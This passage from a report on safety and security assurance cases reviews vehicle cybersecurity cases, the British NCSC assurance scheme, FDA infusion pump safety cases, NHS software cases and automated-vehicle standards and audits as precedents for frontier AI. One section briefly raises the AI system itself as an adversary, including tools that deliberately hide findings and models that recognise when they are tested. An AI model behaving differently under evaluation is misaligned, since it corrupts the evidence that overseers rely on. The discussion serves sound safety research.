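Academic interest in security cases grew faster than their use in practice. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2021), in *Security Assurance Cases*, reviewed 51 papers and found much about why security cases matter and how people might use them, but far less practical guidance on building and maintaining them. Researchers had seldom validated the methods they proposed. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a workshop at a large carmaker where three groups of four employees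 completed the sentence "As a «role» I would use security assurance cases for «usage»". Ten of the company's security experts then picked the five most valuable uses, and the researchers interviewed people in the relevant jobs. The exercise is better evidence of demand for security cases than of their use, because participants described what they would do with them.

Evidence from people who already write assurance cases, mostly for safety, is not much more reassuring. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners and compares them with earlier surveys. Practitioners still find it hard to judge how much confidence a case deserves. Compliance has become a priority for them because more standards require an assurance case now than in 2008. This is worrying because the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case treated it as a requirement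 to get through. The researchers also note that complete cases are hard to obtain for study, and security gives companies another reason to withhold them.

### The cybersecurity case for vehicles

Carmakers were among the first to face a formal requirement for security cases. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, requires manufacturers and suppliers to create a "cybersecurity case" for each system or component they develop. The case must give the argument for the system or component's cybersecurity and support it with the documents engineers produced during development. It does not have to use GSN.

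Engineers first define the system, its boundary, its functions and its surroundings. They then carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment, the security counterpart of a hazard analysis. They list what an attacker might want to compromise, such as the messages that operate the brakes, and work out how someone could do it. They rate the potential harm to safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy, and then rate how feasible the attack is.

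The feasibility rating is a practical answer to the objection about probabilities. Engineers can base it on the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, equipment and access that an attack requires. They might give a very low rating to an attack on the brakes that takes a specialist six months with a laboratory, even though the harm is severe. If somebody then publishes a tool that does the same thing in an afternoon, the rating and the risk both go up, although the car hasn't changed. The standard requires companies to keep monitoring for new threats and vulnerabilities, so they should notice. The rating doesn't give the chance of an attack per year, and two competent engineers could rate the same attack differently.

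The developer can choose whether to commission a cybersecurity assessment, but must justify the choice based on the risk, and someone independent must review the justification. The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. An independent assessor can come from a different department of the same company, and the manufacturer could in principle overrule its own assessor.

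An outside body's power to refuse approval comes from a separate rule, United Nations Regulation No. 155, which the European Union, Japan and others apply. A national approval authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not met the regulation's cybersecurity requirements, including a risk assessment for that type. The regulation does not mention security cases, but a manufacturer with a good one has much of what the authority needs to see. Of the security precedents, this is the closest to the offshore regime, and it keeps all three safeguards in some form. It is recent, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it has reduced successful attacks on cars.

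### The British scheme for connected products

CESG had decided to wait and see, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which inherited its work, eventually took up safety cases. That work included a product certification scheme that CESG had launched in 2011 as a lighter alternative to the Common Criteria. According to Spencer, the scheme soon attracted complaints about cost, delay and "tick box" security, and many product developers did not take part. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and announced the end of its own scheme in 2020. The NCSC made the replacement, Principles Based Assurance, public in 2021, and Spencer counts safety cases among the influences on it.

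*Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, written by Duncan A for the NCSC, explains the procedure. The agency publishes principles and breaks each one into claims. The manufacturer adapts these claims to its product and gathers evidence for or against each. Where the evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the report describes the gap as a risk that the product has not been shown to manage, and the buyer has to deal with it. This is close to what engineers call an assurance deficit, and describing it plainly to the buyer is better than issuing a certificate that conceals it.

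Cyber Resilience Testing, the scheme that now applies this approach, has a narrow scope. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) covers attacks through a product's public-facing connections, chiefly the internet, by "commodity" attackers, meaning those who use widely available techniques. It does not cover how well the product does its job, even if that job is security, so a firewall that is poor at blocking traffic could still do well in the assessment. Developers who expect more capable attackers have to request a further assessment if they want their hardware covered.

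The document is weaker on threat analysis. Only one of its 70 claims concerns threat modelling, the search for ways in which someone might exploit the software, and it covers whether the developers used such techniques, not whether they found the important threats. The NCSC has mostly done the threat analysis in advance and written the results into claims about passwords, updates, logs and so on. The agency says that the document plays the role that a standard plays in older, compliance-based schemes. Doing the analysis in advance is sensible for cheap connected products, which mostly face the same attacks, but it brings back some features of a prescriptive code. A manufacturer whose product has an unusual weakness could support all 70 claims and still miss that weakness.

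BSI, the British standards organisation, says that manufacturers can modify the claims as long as they do not weaken the principle behind them. It also stresses that the scheme sets no minimum level and issues no certificates, so that buyers will not rely on one that does not suit their own risks. Duncan A's description does include a certificate, but it only confirms that an approved laboratory validated the evidence by the proper process and does not certify the product itself.

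A manufacturer can assess its own product or pay one of the NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* test facilities to audit the evidence. NCC Group (2025), which runs one of these facilities, says there were three at launch. By early 2026 they had issued reports on the first products. An assessor who finds many vulnerabilities can report them but cannot keep the product off the market, and there is no pass mark. In 2011, CESG similarly had "advisory powers only" over the products it evaluated and relied on vendors wanting its badge to help with exports, but it could withhold the badge.

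The buyer is therefore the only person in the scheme who can refuse. Spencer recommends that the NCSC examine real purchasing decisions, including ones where only some of the competing products have reports, to see whether customers understand the reports and weigh them properly. He also recommends checking a sample of reports after a year to find out whether newly discovered vulnerabilities undermine their arguments. Without such work, nobody can tell whether the reports lead organisations to buy more secure products. Manufacturers may also hold back from a scheme they expect to disappear, because the earlier schemes were short-lived.

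### Whether this is the precedent that counts for AI

Buck Shlegeris's 2024 Alignment Forum post cited the 2011 York report in calling adversarial safety cases experimental and "not generally recommended". That was a fair description of the report, but by 2024 a vehicle standard required cybersecurity cases and the NCSC had committed itself to claims, arguments and evidence. These developments greatly weaken the criticism that security practitioners do not recommend the method, but they do not answer the criticism that nobody has shown it to work against serious attackers.

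If the danger from AI is adversarial, oil platforms and aircraft engines become weaker precedents. Shlegeris considers information security a bad analogy too, even though it deals with adversaries. He argues that its difficulty, like that of safety engineering, lies mostly in managing complexity, whereas he expects an AI system to be a fairly simple arrangement of software around a component that nobody understands.

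The security precedent seems to fit well for people who misuse an AI system or try to steal it. A developer can state which attackers it has in mind, how skilled they are and how long they would need, as carmakers do, and can revise the ratings when someone publishes a better technique. The fit is only partial because the British scheme concentrates on commodity attackers, while AI companies must also consider governments and determined experts. Very little has been published on security cases for those attackers.

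Security cases are a much less helpful precedent when the possible adversary is the AI system itself, because they assume the product is the target of the attack. They do sometimes distrust people with access to the product, as in the vetting of the coffee cup storeroom. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a development tool could insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report what it finds, making the evidence in the case false. An engineer who suspects a tool can often repeat the check with one from another supplier. But an AI developer gets much of its evidence from the behaviour of the model it suspects, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

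## Safety cases for infusion pumps and health care

In medical devices, the push for safety cases came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could already keep products off the market. In April 2010 it published draft guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit a safety case with each new or modified pump, and it issued the final version in December 2014. Infusion pumps deliver fluids such as nutrients, insulin or painkillers into a patient's body at a controlled rate. American hospitals and other health-care settings had over two million external pumps by 2006.

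Infusion pumps were failing often. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps from 2005 to 2009, along with 87 recalls. FDA put 70 of the recalls in Class II and 14 in Class I, its most serious category, which covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. According to an FDA press release, the reported events included more than 500 deaths. An adverse-event report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and hospitals do not report every failure, so these figures indicate a serious problem but do not measure it precisely.

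The FDA found similar failures across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many came from poor design. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros. Other pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, or left users unsure whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A few gave off sparks or caught fire. The agency acknowledged that responding to these failures case by case had not worked.

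### Why reviewers wanted an argument

Most infusion pumps reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the law on medical devices. The manufacturer must show that the new pump is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. This means the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. Because nearly every new pump has different software, materials or features, manufacturers must submit data on the effects of those differences.

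Charles Weinstock works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which began discussing assurance cases with FDA in 2005 or 2006. In an interview, *Assurance Cases* (Weinstock and Miller), he describes FDA reviewers who received huge amounts of test results and analyses and had about 90 days to accept or reject a device. They could not read everything, and they could not reject a pump just because they had run out of time. With a safety case, a reviewer could follow the argument and check the evidence that mattered most.

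FDA gave a second reason in *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the statement it wrote to justify the paperwork. When a manufacturer modifies a pump, it typically analyses the effect on the part it changed. A case that covers the whole pump is more likely to show how the change affects other parts. For example, if a company fits a brighter screen, the case should help it notice that the battery claim depends on the screen's power use.

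### What a pump's case contains

The final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), defines the system to include the pump, the tubing, any network the pump connects to, the patient, the user and the place of use. The manufacturer has to state who will use the pump and under what conditions, because a pump that works well in an intensive care unit may be dangerous in a home where children can reach it.

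FDA names four hazards that every safety case must address: delivery errors (such as an overdose, underdose or delay), delivery of the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as burns or electric shock. The manufacturer must then identify what could cause each hazard in its own pump. FDA groups these causes under eight headings and gives examples of each.

| Source | Example of a hazard | Possible cause |
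|---|---|---|
| Operational | Uncontrolled flow of the drug | The pump sits much higher than the point where the drug enters the body |
| Environmental | Pump malfunction | Interference from a mobile phone |
| Electrical | Overheating | A faulty heat sink |
| Hardware | Wrong dose entered | The protection against repeated keystrokes fails |
| Software | Failure to sound an alarm | Wrong alarm thresholds |
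| Mechanical | Infusion stops | The motor fails |
| Biological and chemical | The drug loses strength | The drug sticks to the pump's materials |
| Use | The user ignores warnings | The pump displays them too often |

These lists are a starting point, and each manufacturer still has to analyse its own design. FDA asks manufacturers to look at complaints, recalls and published research on similar pumps. It also asks them to argue separately that their hazard analysis is complete, and engineers often call this argument a confidence case. It addresses the danger of an undiscovered hazard, as in the York control-system example. A confidence case cannot prove that nothing is missing, but it makes the manufacturer explain how it searched.

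FDA reviewers check the arguments in a safety case against reports on pumps already in use. If a manufacturer argues that a certain keypad prevents errors, but hospitals keep reporting errors with that keypad, the reviewer can see that the argument is wrong. Nimrod's safety case needed such a check, because its estimate of fuel leaks was far out of line with the fleet's records.

The manufacturer has to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control and show that the control works in the final design. Controls can create hazards too. An alarm that keeps going off may lead a nurse to muffle the speaker, so the case has to cover false alarms as well as missed ones. The FDA does not require GSN or any other format, and it expects the length of the argument to depend on how risky, complex and unfamiliar the pump is.

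### Over-infusion, from claim to evidence

*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009), from the Software Engineering Institute, works through part of an assurance case for an imaginary infusion pump. It covers only the entry of instructions by a nurse or other caregiver, where a mistake can lead to hazards such as over-infusion, in which the patient gets too much of the drug.

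Suppose a nurse enters a rate of 10 millilitres an hour on an infusion pump. The metal contacts under a key can touch several times during a single press, which engineers call key bounce. If the software fails to ignore the extra touches, the pump may register 10 as 100 and give the patient ten times the intended dose.

The top claim is that the pump is safe for use on patients. Weinstock and Goodenough support it with an argument about the known hazards, which they divide into malfunctions and unsafe programming. They leave the malfunctions for others to work out. For programming, they claim that the caregiver enters the instructions accurately and that the instructions suit the patient and the drug.

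Accurate entry depends partly on the pump receiving the values the caregiver meant to enter. Where possible, a barcode reader takes them from the drug's label and the patient's wristband. For typed values, the safety case includes the claim that the keypad's design controls entry errors. The parts of that claim are that one finger cannot easily press two keys, the labels are clear, the layout follows good practice, and the keypad prevents bounce. The evidence on bounce is the keypad's design document, test results, and logs with few or no errors from this cause.

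The rest of the case describes other ways to catch the mistake. Hospital procedures require the caregiver to check the values against the prescription, and in settings such as intensive care a second person checks them too. The pump also has a drug library, which lists minimum and maximum doses for each drug. The pump will warn the nurse about the 100 if the library's limit for this drug is 50 millilitres an hour, but not if the limit is 150. In that case, the patient's safety depends on the keypad and the people checking.

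This shows the reviewer where to look, and some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. Logs contain only errors somebody noticed, and a new pump has no logs of its own when the manufacturer applies to sell it. The double check depends on hospital staff whom the manufacturer does not employ. Weinstock and Goodenough cite procedures manuals and training records for this claim, but these show only what staff should do, and a tired nurse on a night shift may not do it.

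The researchers also state what the pump cannot prevent. For example, it cannot detect that a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin, an antibiotic, for a patient who needs acenocoumarol, a drug that prevents blood clots. They record as an assumption that the prescription is correct, so that nobody reads the top claim as covering such errors.

The case is organised by hazard because a list of requirements can hide the reason for each one. A requirement might be that the pump sounds an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Engineers can test this with old and new batteries and under different loads, and the pump may pass every time. The tests do not show whether 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to hear the alarm, leave another patient and plug the pump in. Starting the argument from the hazard of a dead battery naturally raises that question.

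Besides bounce, FDA's final guidance lists broken valves, damaged tubing and badly calibrated motors as ways a pump can give too much. For these, FDA wants tests of delivery accuracy at the lowest, highest and intermediate flow rates, and under the changes in temperature, pressure and fluid thickness that the pump is likely to meet. If simulated use cannot settle whether a pump is safe, FDA recommends a clinical study. According to *Final Guidance* (2014) in The Gray Sheet, a trade publication on medical devices, this seemed softer than expecting manufacturers to always run one.

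### What manufacturers objected to

Manufacturers seem to have complained mainly about delay, confusion and extra work, and less about whether safety cases suited pumps. The medical company Baxter asked FDA to wait 12 to 18 months while the agency clarified the most confusing provisions, including the request for a safety case, according to FDAnews' *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say*. At an FDA workshop, industry speakers accepted that stricter requirements might reduce recalls but warned that they could also delay safer designs, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*.

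Weinstock also often heard the objection that companies already had hazard analyses and fault trees, so a safety case would only add to their work. He replied that this material was suitable evidence for a safety case, which would let outsiders see how good the work was. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that a company that had done the work well would gain little in safety by rearranging it. The benefit would come mostly from reviewers catching companies that had done it poorly.

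Few people commented on the draft guidance. *FDA Surprised by Lack of Industry Interest in Infusion Pump Guidance* (FDAnews, 2010) reported that in October 2010 an FDA official expressed surprise at how little interest device makers had shown in it. Infusion pumps are not a good example for advocates of AI safety cases who want to cite a field that resisted the method on principle.

The most detailed dispute was about how many hours the paperwork would take. American agencies have to estimate this, and FDA described the exchange in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The draft listed 56 potential hazards, and FDA first allowed about one hour for each. A commenter pointed out that manufacturers would have to reconsider every hazard at several stages of development. FDA agreed that an hour was too little and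 doubled its estimate to 112 hours.

Two more comments arrived in 2013. One commenter had informally surveyed pump makers, who reported an average of 12.83 person-months, with a maximum of 36. Another estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours per hazard. At 160 hours a month, the survey average comes to about 2,050 hours, 18 times FDA's figure. At FDA's assumed rate of $65 an hour, a case would cost about $7,300 by the agency's estimate, $36,400 by the second commenter's and $133,000 by the survey average.

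FDA kept its estimate of 112 hours. It rejected the survey because the commenter had not explained the method or said how many hours were in a month. It accepted that the 560-hour case was comprehensive, but said the figure included work the manufacturer already had to do under its existing design controls. FDA had spent two years developing its own argument structures, and found that most of the effort went into identifying hazards correctly and finding ways to control them. Since the law already required this work, FDA did not count it in the hours needed for the safety case.

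FDA's answer may be a fair way to count the costs, though a company that had been doing its hazard analysis badly would still have to pay to do it properly. The answer also makes pumps a less encouraging precedent for AI, because pump makers already had a legal duty to control their designs and an international standard for managing device risks. For them, the safety case was an addition to a hazard analysis. An AI company without a comparable hazard analysis would have to do that expensive work first.

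### The trial and the final guidance

According to FDA, manufacturers' first safety cases were not particularly successful. The Gray Sheet reported this on 30 August 2010, four months after the draft, in *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (CDRH is the FDA centre that regulates devices). The result is unsurprising, since few manufacturers had written a safety case before and FDA had not yet given them much help. Richard Chapman, who ran the branch that reviewed pumps, also said that preparing safety cases was slowing submissions down, in *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

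FDA used this period as a trial covering 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. Its summary, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, reports that safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications, with no significant change in the time FDA spent on reviews. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions.

This is more evidence than most fields have that the method works, but it is weak. The summary gives no figures for these changes and does not describe the comparison group. There were only thirty submissions, and FDA was also trying to improve the same companies' pumps in other ways. It had written to all of the companies about design failures and offered to check their software, and in November 2011 it began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers. More clearances could mean that the pumps had improved, or only that the companies had become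 better at making them look safe on paper, as happened with the Nimrod.

The final guidance includes advice based on the cases that reviewers had seen, such as the separate argument about completeness, and recommends that manufacturers talk to FDA early. It is not binding, although in 2010 FDA intended to turn the draft into a "special control", which would have required manufacturers of new and existing pumps to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent. In its Federal Register notice of the final guidance, FDA said that it had adopted most of the recommendations in the comments, but did not explain why it had dropped this plan.

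A manufacturer can therefore use another approach if it satisfies the law. But it has good reason to submit a safety case, because the agency that recommends the method also decides whether the pump can go on sale. Weinstock said that companies had started writing cases while the guidance was still a draft because they could "see the writing on the wall".

Independent review is strong in one respect, since FDA can refuse clearance and a manufacturer cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. FDA can also withhold clearance if it finds serious problems when inspecting the factory. But FDA decides whether a pump is equivalent to an older one, whereas HSE decided whether to accept an offshore operator's safety case. If the older pump was mediocre, a new one could meet FDA's test without being very safe. FDA also planned no additional reviewers for the cases because it assumed they would fit into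 the existing review time.

### Spread and results

FDA had hoped to use assurance cases beyond infusion pumps. In January 2011 it announced that it would evaluate them as part of a plan to strengthen 510(k) reviews generally, with pumps as the first test. The practice does not seem to have spread far among other American devices. *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, calls the pump guidance "somewhat unusual" for requesting a safety case. In 2023 FDA updated its general guidance on device software and added a cover note to the pump guidance, which remains separate.

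Companies kept writing safety cases for pumps. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer recalls being told in 2017 to build one for an FDA submission. The team already had design documents, risk files and test reports, and the engineer could not see what another document would add. The engineer later came to value the method and now recommends it for AI used in medicine. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the idea was still unfamiliar to some people in the industry three years after the final guidance.

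Nobody appears to have shown that safety cases made pumps safer for patients. FDA reports that its inspections of manufacturers found fewer problems over time, but the inspections, rather than the safety cases, could explain the decline. Failures have also continued. In February 2020, Becton Dickinson CareFusion 303 recalled its Alaris pump system because software and other errors could delay, speed up or interrupt an infusion. FDA linked the system to 55 injuries and one death, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA alerts providers to infusion pump danger* (2020).

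The recall does not show that safety cases failed either. FDA asked for a case only when a manufacturer applied to sell a new or modified pump, so hospitals could keep using older pumps that had none. If hospitals replaced a tenth of their pumps each year, and each new pump caused half as many injuries as the one it replaced, total injuries would fall by 5% after one year and 25% after five. FDA was also urging manufacturers and users to report more problems, and the extra reports could easily hide a fall of that size.

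Outside researchers cannot easily examine the safety cases, because FDA treats them like the rest of a 510(k) submission and keeps trade secrets and commercially confidential information in them private. A careful comparison of pumps with and without safety cases would probably have to come from FDA or from manufacturers willing to share their data.

### Should hospitals write safety cases?

An infusion pump has a manufacturer, a specification and a limited set of functions. A hospital ward is harder to describe because its patients, staff and equipment change constantly, and people adapt procedures when they are busy. *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a study by the Health Foundation, a British charity, describes the core of a safety case as an argument that an organisation has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and arranged to monitor them. A pump maker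 can make a serious attempt to identify all the risks, but for a ward it is difficult even to say what those would include.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known discussion of whether safety cases could move from industry to hospitals. Kelly and Habli of York co-wrote this review, and Clymer's paper took its count of six British industries from it.

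They cautiously suggested that providers might use safety cases to set out their risks, but not as a regulatory requirement to show that safety had reached an acceptable level. A hospital could learn from writing down why it thinks a ward is safe, and where that reasoning is weak, without having to persuade a regulator. People in health care had shown interest in safety cases for devices and software, but hardly anyone had explored using them to manage and regulate care as a whole.

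*The development of safety cases for healthcare services* (Sujan et al., 2015) describes attempts to write such cases. It concludes that they could help providers look for risks before patients come to harm, but that safety management and regulation are less mature in health care than in the industries that already use the method. Health care might have to change the purpose and use of safety cases, and practitioners and regulators would need training.

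Health care had learned to be careful about borrowing techniques from other industries, because incident reporting and failure modes and effects analysis had sometimes given disappointing results. Clymer's procedure follows failure modes and effects analysis and may still work well at AI companies, but the method's mixed record in hospitals is a reason not to assume that a technique will work as well in a new field as it did in the old one.

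The review therefore gives little support to the argument that AI companies should follow the six industries in using safety cases. Sujan's group studied all six and still did not recommend that health care adopt safety cases in their usual regulatory form. Clymer's group wants a developer to show that a catastrophe is unlikely, which is much closer to the use that Sujan's group hesitated to recommend for hospitals.

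### Clinical safety cases for software

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has required manufacturers of health information technology to submit clinical safety cases since 2013 (Sujan and Habli, 2023, *Changing the patient safety mindset*). This technology includes electronic records and prescribing software, which can harm patients by showing a doctor the wrong allergy or dropping a drug from a list.

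The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a qualified clinician, to oversee the hazard analysis and approve the safety case. The hospital that installs the software must also assess the risks of using it there, since the same software can be safe on one ward and dangerous on another where staff use it differently. Although a hospital can decide not to install a system, the officer who approves the safety case works for the manufacturer. The arrangement therefore has a bounded scope and a hazard analysis, but its independent review is much weaker than the FDA's review of pumps.

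Sujan and Habli describe health software as an area with a narrow technological focus and limited organisational support, but they think safety cases would be a valuable addition to wider work on patient safety. This wider use was still a proposal after a decade in which safety cases had been compulsory for software.

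## Safety cases for automated vehicles

Of the fields that adopted safety cases, automated driving is the closest to frontier AI. An automated vehicle is less predictable than an infusion pump, which follows rules that programmers wrote and does one narrow job. Much of the vehicle's software learns from examples, so nobody has written down how it recognises a cyclist, and on public roads it can meet things its makers never thought of.

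### What the older standards left to the driver

Carmakers already had a standard for faults, ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011 and covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.AI test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the software wrongly treated tiny rounding errors as a mistake about the car's location. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

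A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The Nimrod aircraft may have been lost in a similar way, without any part failing. Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are safe and whether they are known. They make the known unsafe situations safer and search for unknown ones with simulations and long test drives.

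ISO 26262 requires a safety case, but one that argues only about malfunctions. Engineers had also grown used to having a driver, which was a problem for driverless cars. Under ISO 26262 they rate a hazard partly by how easily people could avoid the harm, so an unexpected tug on the steering gets a milder rating if most drivers could correct it. Without a driver, there is no longer a reason for the milder rating. *UL 4600*, a Semiconductor Engineering article written before the standard of that name came out, describes the standard's purpose as changing established measures that assume a driver is present.

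Drivers also do many jobs that no one had thought of as safety functions. They notice strange noises, check that the doors are shut, pull over when a police officer waves them to the side, and get out after a collision to see whether anyone is under the car. A company that removes the driver has to list these jobs and show what will do each one.

### What UL 4600 asks for

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety standards organisation, developed UL 4600 to fill this gap. According to Underwriters Laboratories, it worked with Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at the company Edge Case Research, and a panel of outside stakeholders voted on the text. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required "a claim-based safety case". UL 4600's requirements cover what the case must address and how coherent its argument must be, and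 they include no pass-or-fail test for the car.

The case has to define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Unlike an oil platform, a car can move outside the scope of its safety case. A car approved only for clear weather may meet fog ten minutes after setting off, so it has to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond safely. Engineers call the end of that response a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop in a place where the car is unlikely to cause a crash.

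For hazard identification, UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts, much as FDA did for pumps. A developer has to consider the prompts and explain why it sets any aside. The current text, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, states that the lists are not exhaustive and that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The standard covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. It leaves most of information security to other standards, and carmakers address it in the cybersecurity case that ISO/SAE 21434 requires.

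The standard also assumes that developers will not have found every hazard when the cars go into service. Developers therefore attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the case and monitor them on the road. If a case claims that a car will enter a closed lane less than once in ten million miles, and the fleet does so three times in its first million, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to change the car or the case. If the cars keep encountering kinds of hazard that are not on the list, and the rate is not falling, the hazard analysis is unfinished.

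Review is the weakest of these requirements. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on Koopman's blog, describes two kinds of assessment. People within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether its claims can be traced to evidence. The developer does not have to show the case to any third party, so the assessor can be a colleague from another department. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements without revealing the contents of the case. UL 4600 gives no reviewer the power to keep a car off the road.

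The same page answers two objections. The first was that it was too early for a standard, which would lock in outdated technology. The answer was that UL 4600 is used to judge the explanation of why a vehicle is safe, whatever its technology. Koopman had also said, when the first edition came out, that the approach left room for a quickly evolving technology. This deals with the worry about lock-in, but a standard that accepts any sound explanation depends heavily on who judges it. The second objection was about trade secrets, and the reply was that nobody has to disclose any.

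### Arguing about a component that learned

Learned software made requirements harder to specify and to trace to code. Engineers working to older standards write down what the software must do, write code to do it, and trace each requirement to the lines that satisfy it. A neural network that recognises pedestrians consists of millions of numbers adjusted during training, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to detect children to particular lines of code. Nor could anyone write a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like.

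The main answer came from York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building a safety argument about one machine-learned component inside a larger system, such as the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system. Hawkins and his co-author Habli had already written about safety cases in other fields. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and the evidence for it.

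1. *Scope.* The developer describes the car, its operational design domain, what the detector does and which hazards it contributes to. There are at least two: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes hard for nobody and the car behind runs into it.
2. *Requirements.* The developer turns the hazards into requirements that engineers can test. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and takes half a second to start braking, which uses up about 7 metres. On a dry road it might need another 14 metres to stop, and on a wet one 24. If the domain includes rain, the detector has to find a pedestrian at least 31 metres away. If it excludes rain, 21 metres will do.
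3. *Data.* The developer argues that the training pictures suit those requirements. They need people at 31 metres in the rain, wheelchair users, children, and people half hidden by parked cars, all with accurate labels.
4. *Learning.* The developer records how it trained the network and justifies the choice of model.
5. *Verification.* Engineers test the network on pictures that the people who trained it have not seen.
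6. *Deployment.* The developer shows that the detector still meets its requirements in the actual car, with the real camera and computer, and that the system copes when the detector gets something wrong.

The fifth stage is easy to get wrong because the detector's misses may not be independent. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in one picture out of ten, and the camera takes five pictures before the car has to brake. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss all five once in 100,000 times. But the five pictures show the same person in the same coat in front of the same hedge, so a detector that misses the first will probably miss the others, and the true figure could be close to one in ten.

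*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the AMLAS process to a pedestrian emergency braking system. The process yields 34 separate items of safety evidence, which shows how much work a single component takes. The researchers used a demonstration system that drives in a simulator, in a deliberately minimal operational design domain, and published the whole safety case. They showed that a team can complete an AMLAS argument, but a simulation cannot show whether such an argument would hold up on real roads.

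AMLAS does not remove the original difficulty, which now arises in the third stage. Since nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like, the collection of pictures serves as the specification. The safety claim therefore depends on how closely those pictures resemble the streets where the car will drive. This is an assurance deficit, and AMLAS at least requires the developer to argue about it openly. The method also needs a particular vehicle with a particular job, because the 31 metres came from the car's speed and brakes, not the network.

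### Waymo's case and its auditors

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has explained its method in more detail than most operators. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how the company decides whether its vehicles are safe enough for public roads without a human driver. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Below it, Waymo divides hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software, its behaviour in traffic, and the running of the service, including problems such as a car stopping in a bad place. Waymo presents its claims in tables of ordinary English instead of GSN diagrams.

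Waymo then reviews the case in two directions. Working down from the top claim, reviewers ask whether the claims beneath it are enough to support it. Working up from the evidence, they ask whether each result is credible. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests expose the software to dangers such as another car cutting across its path. Working down, reviewers check whether the tests cover enough kinds of danger to support a claim about driving in traffic, and working up, they check whether the simulator behaves like a real road and whether the engineers ran the tests properly. Waymo says it designed the process to limit confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Haddon-Cave found much the same habit behind the Nimrod safety case.

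Waymo treats its estimates before launch as predictions, which it later compares with what its cars do on the road in a given operational design domain. This is sensible, but outsiders can check only the method, because Waymo has published how it builds its safety case but not the case itself. A reader cannot look up what it claims about roadworks, for instance.

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, whose staff advise cars in confusing situations (Waymo, 2025). According to the trade site EVMagz, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains the safety case, including its policy documents and management. They also spent several days inspecting the remote assistance operation on site and found that it followed an industry group's guidelines.

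TÜV SÜD's audit was more serious than QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod case, but Waymo underwent it voluntarily, and TÜV SÜD could not have taken its cars off the road. The audit also mainly covered process, and an auditor can confirm that Waymo reviews and updates its claims without finding out whether a particular claim is true.

On 20 December 2025, a month after the announcement, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. According to the California Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Remote staff can handle cars that get stuck one at a time, but the power cut affected a large part of the fleet at once. Waymo later updated its software to handle dead signals better. The fleet has kept growing, and in August 2026 The Star's *Waymo is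 growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

### The Cruise crash

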